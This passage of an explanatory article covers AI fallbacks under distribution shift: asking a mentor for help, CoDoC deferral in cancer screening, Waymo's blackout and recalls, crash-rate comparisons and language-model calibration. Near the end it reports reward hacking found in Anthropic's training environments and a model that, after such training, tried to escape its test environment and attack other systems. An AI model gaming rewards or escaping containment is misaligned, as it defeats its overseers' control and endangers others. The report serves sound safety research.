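3. On the other steps, check the action that the chosen policy proposes. If the current input is further than a set distance from every stored input on which the mentor took that action, ask the mentor and store the answer.
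4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much risk each mistake adds. The distance check works because of an assumption called *local generalisation*, which holds that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

The first term is how safe the mentor's action for x is. The second is how safe it would be to copy, on x, what the mentor did on x′. Suppose a drone's mentor turned left when a crane was 60 metres ahead, and the drone is now 58 metres from a similar crane. If L is 0.001 per metre, copying the turn lowers the drone's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points.

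For inputs in n dimensions, the regret is at most on the order of (dL/σ)·T^(−1/(2n+1))·log T. The number of questions is at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))·((d/σ)·log T + Dⁿ), where D is the largest distance between two inputs. As T grows, the regret and the share of steps with a question both approach zero, but very slowly if n is large. Over a million steps with one-dimensional inputs, the powers of T alone give a regret of 0.01 and questions on 10% of steps. With ten dimensions, they give 0.52 and 72%.

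### Why asking still depends on generalisation

Asking for help is a form of error containment, but deciding when to ask requires the agent to generalise, because it has to judge whether the mentor's answer for one input also applies to another. Plaut and colleagues proved that without local generalisation, success is impossible even with a simple class of policies and well-spread inputs. In the worst case, any departure from the mentor's action would be fatal.

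*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from radiology. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an agent that measured similarity by size alone. The agent would need a representation in which those two spots were far apart. It would have to measure distances in that representation correctly, which the paper compares to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, but it wouldn't have to know what the representation is.

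No such detector exists. For example, an agent that relied on the features of the classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks could mistake a dog for a cat and not ask a human.

The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee to agents whose actions change what happens next. In the earlier model, the mentor and the agent face the same inputs, so an agent that has entered a dead end adds no further regret as long as it acts well there. The newer model runs the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. If the mentor avoids the dead end, the agent's regret includes all the reward it loses by being stuck.

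Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can earn nearly as much per step as the mentor while asking on a shrinking share of steps, even when it can never start again. Total regret over T steps is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, measured as a sum, so an algorithm that reliably avoids irreparable errors also earns a good reward. Apart from other factors, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, that rate still means asking on 53% of a million steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the algorithm as not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

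All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless. The earlier paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. In that paper's setup, the mentor also answers before the agent has to act, however many questions arrive.

### Learning when to defer

Screening for disease meets some of these conditions. A scan can usually wait a few hours, and a radiologist is already available to read it. But radiologists make mistakes too, so deferring a case is useful only if the radiologist is more likely than the AI to get it right. Chow's rule doesn't account for this, because it uses a fixed penalty for abstaining. If the AI reads one type of scan correctly 70% of the time and radiologists 65%, the AI should keep those scans despite its low confidence. If it reads another type correctly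 90% of the time and radiologists 97%, it should defer them.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system that learns this comparison from past cases. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged. For each past case, it needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the patient's true condition. It estimates how well the AI and the clinicians do at each score, then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. A setting controls the weight given to *sensitivity* (the share of sick people detected) relative to *specificity* (the share of healthy people cleared).

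Screening datasets contain few cases of disease, so many different cut-offs fit them equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine where it defers. Smoothing worked about as well as searching for cut-offs directly when datasets were large, and better when there were few cases to learn from.

The table shows how CoDoC performed in breast screening. Each cell gives sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent.

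| Setting | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK, deferring to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US, deferring to one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is lower in the UK test than in the US one partly because the UK study counted cancers found years after the scan, while the US study counted only those confirmed within 120 days. In UK *double reading*, two people interpret each scan and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this process, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The US result is less certain because its test set contained only about 30 cancers.

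Deferral didn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka. With three of the systems, CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points and kept sensitivity about the same. It didn't improve on the other two, which were much more accurate than the radiologists.

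To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two systems, the team trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, deferral offered almost no gain. The radiologists were not reliably better than the AI at any level of the AI's confidence, so no rule based on that confidence could have found the right cases to defer.

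CoDoC also worked on a new population. One of the breast-screening systems became less accurate at a US centre whose patients it had not trained on, but with CoDoC it cleared 3.2 percentage points more of the healthy women than the local readers did, with 55% fewer human readings and non-inferior sensitivity. CoDoC had learned when to defer to a human by training on 8,783 labelled cases from that centre, 139 of them with cancer. This is a good way to prepare for a shift, but only if the hospital knows about it beforehand.

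Later studies used simpler rules. In a Dutch study described by The ASCO Post, the AI decided alone when it was confident and sent the other scans to two radiologists. The study tested this on 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women. According to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), recall and cancer detection rates stayed close to those of normal practice. One of the researchers, quoted by RSNA, the society that published the study, expects that some women will eventually go home without a radiologist seeing their scan, but said "we're not there yet".

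A Norwegian study gives an idea of what such a policy would miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of scans with the lowest risk scores. This group included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or about one per 6,700 scans. It also included 625 of the 1,812 cancers that appeared between screenings, after the normal process had cleared the women.

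The Swedish MASAI trial was more cautious and had a person review every case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and supported the radiologists as they read. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that this cut the workload by 44.3% in the trial's early results. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, with the same false-positive rate. MASAI is stronger evidence than the CoDoC tests because it was a randomised trial in which radiologists actually worked with the system. However, it tested AI as a way to allocate human attention, so it doesn't show how safe it is for AI to decide alone.

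### Taking over after a long wait or many false alarms

The CoDoC tests used readings from clinicians who had read every case, but people may perform differently when they see only the cases a system sends them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Deferral could therefore help radiologists if it concentrates the cancers in a smaller set of scans. The same effect works against a person who supervises a reliable machine, because the errors they are looking for become rarer as the machine improves.

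Attention also fades with time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch. A safety driver in a self-driving car that rarely makes mistakes has a similar task.

Even a person who responds to an alert can be slow to take over. In the driving simulator study *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. A system that relies on drivers to take over has to warn them early enough for slow drivers to respond, or have another fallback until they are ready.

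Early warnings bring more false alarms, and these make people slower to respond. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work for *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these nurses had heard in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next alarm. The study was observational, so busier shifts may explain part of the delay.

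Chow's rule can favour acting on alarms that are usually false, as with the drone's monitor, but it assumes that the fallback works equally well every time. If the fallback is a person, each false alarm may make the next response slower.

A company can keep its staff alert by having a few people serve many machines, so that they answer questions all day instead of watching one machine that rarely needs them. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, does this. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants answer questions from the cars' software, which can accept or reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Sharing staff this way works as long as few cars need help at the same time.

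### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's regulatory filing (2026), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. The car then waits until the assistant responds.

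Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. Around 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

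The cars mostly handled the dark signals, crossing more than 7,000 that day according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the filing also lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to move the car in the rest. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so dark traffic lights did not cause all of the stops.

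The stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes and that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff could not reach Waymo quickly. They called its hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

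One car that waits ten seconds at a junction does little harm, but the fallback itself becomes a danger when many cars wait for minutes during an emergency. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

Outsiders can't easily check how close other fleets are to the same problem. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to give regulators the number of stopped cars. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later. When a US senator asked seven companies about their remote staff, none revealed how often those staff have to help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

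### How a surge of requests overwhelms the staff

This can happen to a company that seems to have plenty of staff. Suppose 800 cars share ten assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once every 80 minutes, so ten requests arrive each minute and half of the assistants are free.

If the cars run into trouble independently, this is more than enough. In ten minutes, the company can expect 100 requests, give or take about ten, and the staff can answer 200. By standard queueing formulas, the average wait is about a fifth of a second. Chance alone would practically never produce 200 requests in ten minutes.

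In a blackout, the cars no longer run into trouble independently. Suppose each car now requests help three times as often, so that at first 30 requests arrive each minute. The assistants answer 20, so the queue initially grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, about 180 cars are standing still. The queue eventually stops growing, but only because waiting cars don't send new requests. It levels off at 267 cars, when the other 533 send 20 requests a minute.

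| Requests per moving car | Cars standing still once the queue settles | Time each request takes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | About 5 | 30 seconds |
| 3 times normal | 267 | 13 minutes |
| 5 times normal | 480 | 24 minutes |
| 10 times normal | 640 | 32 minutes |

The situation gets worse if the queue slows the assistants down. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor handling of excess requests could make delays spiral, and notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant may then have to free one car before another can move. If each answer took a minute instead of 30 seconds, a threefold surge would leave 533 cars standing still.

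To keep up with a tenfold surge, the company would need at least 50 assistants, but only five would be busy on a normal day. It could borrow staff from other cities, since a blackout in San Francisco does not affect Phoenix. But a faulty software update could trigger help requests from cars in every city at once.

The theorems about asking a mentor bound how many questions an agent asks over a whole run, but not how many arrive at the same moment. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so an input that is unfamiliar to one is likely to be unfamiliar to all. A company that plans its staff around the average number of requests will have too few people when the whole fleet needs help at once.

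### Letting the cars decide

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request confirmation less often. The company said it had introduced the requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason the traffic lights are dark. A Waymo manager said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert now also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

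In the example, if the cars handled nine out of ten uncertain cases alone, even a tenfold surge would bring only the usual ten requests a minute. The regional marking also lets one person give an answer that applies to all the cars, because their requests concern the same blackout. It gives each car better evidence too, since a single light that looks dark might be a camera fault, but in a blacked-out district the light is almost certainly off.

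This remedy relies less on containment and more on generalisation. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars can often cross without help, but Waymo has not said how many of them an assistant had confirmed. A crossing made with human approval is weaker evidence that the car would have been safe alone. If the software misjudges some of the junctions where it used to ask, the new policy will replace delays with collisions. Waymo has already had to recall its software over other driving errors.

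Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for major failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. More staff would help in a blackout like the one in December, when the cars could still contact remote staff. Smith points out that the cars would have had no remote help if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communication. An earthquake could cut off communication in this way, and each car would then need to get out of the road on its own.

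## What have robotaxis shown in service?

Robotaxi companies in the United States must report safety defects and their remedies to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Outsiders can use these reports to trace a failure from the first unfamiliar input to the attempted fix, which is possible for few other uses of AI. Waymo filed at least five reports between December 2025 and November 2026. Such a filing is called a recall, but the cars seldom have to be brought in for repair, because Waymo owns them all and can change their software or routes remotely. Waymo writes the filings, so the causes given in them are the company's own account.

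In some of these cases the car failed to recognise what was ahead. In others it recognised the situation but still did the wrong thing, so better recognition would not have prevented the error.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek.

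The car detected the flood, but slowing down was an inadequate response because deep water can carry off a slow car as well as a fast one. The safe state was a full stop on the dry road before the flood, and the car had the information it needed to choose that.

Waymo first responded by narrowing its cars' operational design domain. On the day of the accident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to stop them from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The restriction covered all 3,791 recalled cars and required no new software for recognising or avoiding water.

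The flood-risk limit failed a month later in Atlanta, when a downpour on 20 May flooded the streets and trapped an empty Waymo car in standing water. Waymo said the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before the company's own triggers took effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Such a limit protects the cars only from floods that somebody predicts in time.

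Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for a local newspaper, was riding in another Waymo car during the same storm. She says in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) that the car got stuck three times, turning a 20-minute trip into one of two and a half hours, and once drove into a flooded road at normal speed. This differs from the San Antonio failure because the car didn't slow down, so it probably hadn't recognised the water at all. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with causes that no weather forecast would predict, such as a burst water main.

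Waymo paused its service in six southern cities during the storms that followed, and spent the summer on a longer-term remedy. Its cars drove in San Antonio for a few weeks without customers before service resumed there in September. By then the software was better at detecting and avoiding floodwater, and its weather alerts reacted faster, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). By October Waymo described the problem as fixed, Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports.

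*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes a storm that flooded streets in the city on 18 November. Several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams, and the company suspended service. A car that blocks a street is less dangerous than one that drives into a creek, so this may be an improvement. But seven months after the first accident, Waymo still relied on taking its cars off the road when streets flooded.

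### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. The spring dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn dates come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and from two articles on Waymo's November filing, Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

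| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo acts to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
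| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo recalls 4,488 cars |

The six cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Road authorities had planned the closures, so Waymo could in principle have kept the cars away by marking the closed zones on the cars' maps, even if the cars read signs poorly.

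The seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. With the second fault, a car could detect the cones correctly and still enter the closed lane. One passenger quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) described a car that went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police.

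The June remedy addressed both causes. Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones and raised the zones' priority relative to other hazards. It also added containment for cars that entered a zone anyway. A car would slow down when it detected that it might be in one, and remote assistants could do more to help it. Waymo made separate operational changes to try to keep its cars out of planned construction zones.

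The number of entries hardly changed. Waymo's filings list 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because the number of recalled cars had grown by 16% and the cars may have driven more on freeways. Outsiders can't tell without the freeway mileage for each period. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries.

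The entries also came in clusters. Of the 24 in the two filings, 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. As in the San Francisco blackout, cars with the same software had trouble at around the same time, so one entry can warn of others. Blocking a stretch of road for the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a closed lane there might prevent later entries, such as the six that followed the first on 18 May.

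The three entries on 9 November are the clearest evidence against a partial restriction. Three days earlier, Waymo had made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing Wilkins quotes. Cars that still use freeways can meet a closure the company hasn't been told about, and avoiding it then depends on whether they recognise the cones. On 10 November, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

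California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and changed Waymo's permit. The order applied only in California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in every city. This withdrawal was also the interim remedy in the November recall. At the end of the month, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

A complete freeway ban is far more dependable than the earlier limits, because a car can read from its map whether a road is a freeway, without having to recognise a cone or predict a storm. But the ban reduces coverage, since passengers lose the fast route across a city and some trips become too slow to be worth taking.

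### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly passed such buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district documented one case in which a student was still in the road.

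Waymo found that its cars recognised the bus and slowed or stopped for it as they should, but then set off again too early (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had programmed them to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, so a waiting car drove on if it calculated that it was in the way. This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The new predictions led some cars to calculate wrongly that they were blocking a bus that was waiting for children.

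Engineers could easily have missed this if they had tested only the prediction software, because the harm came from how another part of the system used its output. Any improvement in generalisation also changes the inputs to every later component, so engineers have to test the whole car again.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that prioritised staying still for the bus over getting out of the way. Austin's school district had counted 20 violations by 5 December, the last of them after the fix, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

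In one later case, the error came from the human fallback. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, covers an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Requesting help led to a worse outcome than staying stopped would have, because the system treated the mistaken answer as permission to go.

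The school district had by then asked Waymo to stop operating around school pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to Wilkins in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. The limit would have been as easy to follow as a freeway ban, because a car needs only a clock and a map to follow it. Waymo would have lost some rides on school days, but the limit would have protected children from failures that nobody had yet diagnosed, including a remote assistant's mistake.

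On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, so a count from the cars' own logs would be stronger evidence.

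A second recall filed on 19 November also involved a car that obeyed a signal and then lost track of it. The car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver who loses sight of an officer normally assumes that the last instruction still holds. Waymo had changed the software by 6 November, before filing the recall.

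### When the fallback causes the injury

The worst known failure of a robotaxi's fallback happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her before stopping. It then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour and injuring her severely.

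The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the accident for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. Pulling over after such a collision is often safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but only if nobody is in front of the car or under it. The software had lost track of the woman, so the fallback of pulling over relied on the perception system when that system was wrong.

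Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test programme of a few million miles would probably not have revealed the fault. At that rate, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, as NHTSA said Waymo's did in 2025, would have such a collision once every 5 to 50 weeks. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

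Knudsen's ride in Atlanta included a harmless version of the same problem. Her car first got stuck when it pulled into a flooded church car park for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. In both cases the engineers had a reasonable fallback for ordinary trouble, but the conditions that triggered it also made it unsafe.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

We can't tell from a list of recalls whether human drivers would have done better. When the Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus in January, five other vehicles also passed the bus. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

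According to NPR, Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. By June 2026 the figure for serious injuries was 92%, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes from September. Waymo's self-reported safety record therefore improved during the same year as the recalls.

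In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo researchers counted crashes involving cars with nobody at the wheel, whoever was at fault, and divided by the miles driven. They calculated the human rate from police-reported crashes and mileage data for the same areas, correcting for minor crashes that drivers never report and giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries was 85% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare.

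Insurance data also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a 2024 study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent car models, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. NPR mentions two independent analyses, by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that also supported Waymo's safety claim.

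Waymo's cars stay parked during the worst storms, while a human average normally includes people who drive through them, so the comparison favours Waymo. Suppose that 2% of human driving takes place in storms and is five times as dangerous per mile as the rest. A fleet that drove as well as people in good weather and never went out in storms would have about 7% fewer crashes per mile than the human average. This advantage comes entirely from a narrower operational design domain, but it is much too small to explain a reduction of 90%.

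A more serious limitation for the question of unfamiliar inputs is that a crash rate averages over all miles, and nearly all of them are ordinary. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, 10,000 of them past closed lanes, and has 91% fewer crashes than human drivers everywhere else. If it crashed 100 times as often as an average human driver on those 10,000 miles, its overall reduction would still be 90%. The closed lanes would barely affect the published figure, although the fleet would be very dangerous for the people working there.

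The crash figures also leave out dangerous acts that didn't cause a collision, such as the autumn's closed-lane entries and the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall. Regulators have to judge these acts by what could have happened, as California did when it banned the freeway trips, citing the workers and equipment in the construction zones.

Deaths are too rare for a confident comparison at these distances. The US road death rate is about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have a 30% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. A good record on one kind of road also doesn't show that the cars will be safe on another. Waymo's early figures came mostly from city streets, so they were little help in predicting how the cars would behave at a row of cones on a freeway.

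## What have language models and their agents shown?

The developer of a large language model can seldom be sure that a request is new to the model, whereas a robotaxi company knows which roads its cars have driven and can tell when a row of cones on a freeway is new to them. A language model learns to predict the next word from a collection of text that covers much of the public internet and that nobody has read in full. As with image models, a good answer to an odd request may only mean that the training data contained something similar. Outsiders usually can't check, because many developers don't publish their training data.

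Training also has several stages, and an input can be familiar from one stage but not from another. In *post-training*, which follows pretraining, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses and reward it for answers that people prefer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give the example of a programming request in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered the code, while post-training never included that format. The model then fails to follow the instruction although it has the knowledge, and more code in the training data wouldn't help. They call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlikely under any stage that matters for the task. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires a sample of the training data, as does using detectors such as feature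 distance.

### Skill and conduct

Many language models now work as *agents*, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code to carry out a task in many steps. In new conditions, an agent needs to keep both its skills, such as finding the fault in an unfamiliar program, and its good conduct, which includes staying within the limits of the task and stopping when an action might hurt somebody. An agent can keep its skills but lose its good conduct, much as the agent in CoinRun still dodged obstacles expertly while running past the coin. Such an agent can do more damage than one that loses both.

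An agent may have learned its bad conduct in training, so a distribution shift isn't always the cause. In *reward hacking*, a model earns the reward in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the training environments it was using. As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed such shortcuts, and the bad conduct generalised beyond them. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems, which it had not done to a comparable degree before that training.

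### Overconfident, but less so when right

A language model needs some measure of its uncertainty to abstain at the right moments. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested whether the model's own probabilities can provide one. They gave 14 chat models about 21,000 multiple-choice questions, each worded in two ways, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose.

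Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found good calibration in models with only pretraining, and poor calibration in the one post-trained model they checked. Together the two studies suggest that post-training worsens calibration, although Plaut and colleagues didn't test the same models before and after it.

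For the ten most accurate models, right answers still had higher probabilities than wrong ones in practically every test, and the difference was larger for better models. To test whether this difference was useful, Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *c* points. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is two thirds for *c* = 2.

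Because the models were overconfident, Plaut and colleagues instead chose each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers. The scores below are points per 100 questions with c = 2.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | Score if it always answers | Score if it may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
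| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Falcon's improvement means little, because a model that never answers scores 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the best example of the value of abstaining. It was right about two thirds of the time, so its score was almost 0 when it answered everything, but its confidence was good enough to identify many of its errors. With c = 1, abstaining added only 4.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.3 for GPT-4 Turbo.

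These models date from 2023 and 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them. The test also involved no deliberate shift, since the 20 questions came from the same datasets as the rest. Results on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, hint at what a shift might do. The models were about as accurate on it as on the other datasets, but their confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.579, compared with 0.719 on a set of school science questions. A confidence threshold that works for the science questions might catch few of the errors on pronouns.

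Multiple-choice tests also leave out questions with no right answer, since every question in these datasets has exactly one correct letter. If someone asks in free text when a person who never existed was born, the model has no list to choose from, and its probabilities are harder to interpret. They can be low because there are several good ways to word the answer or because there is no good answer. Plaut and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work.

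### One instruction to quit

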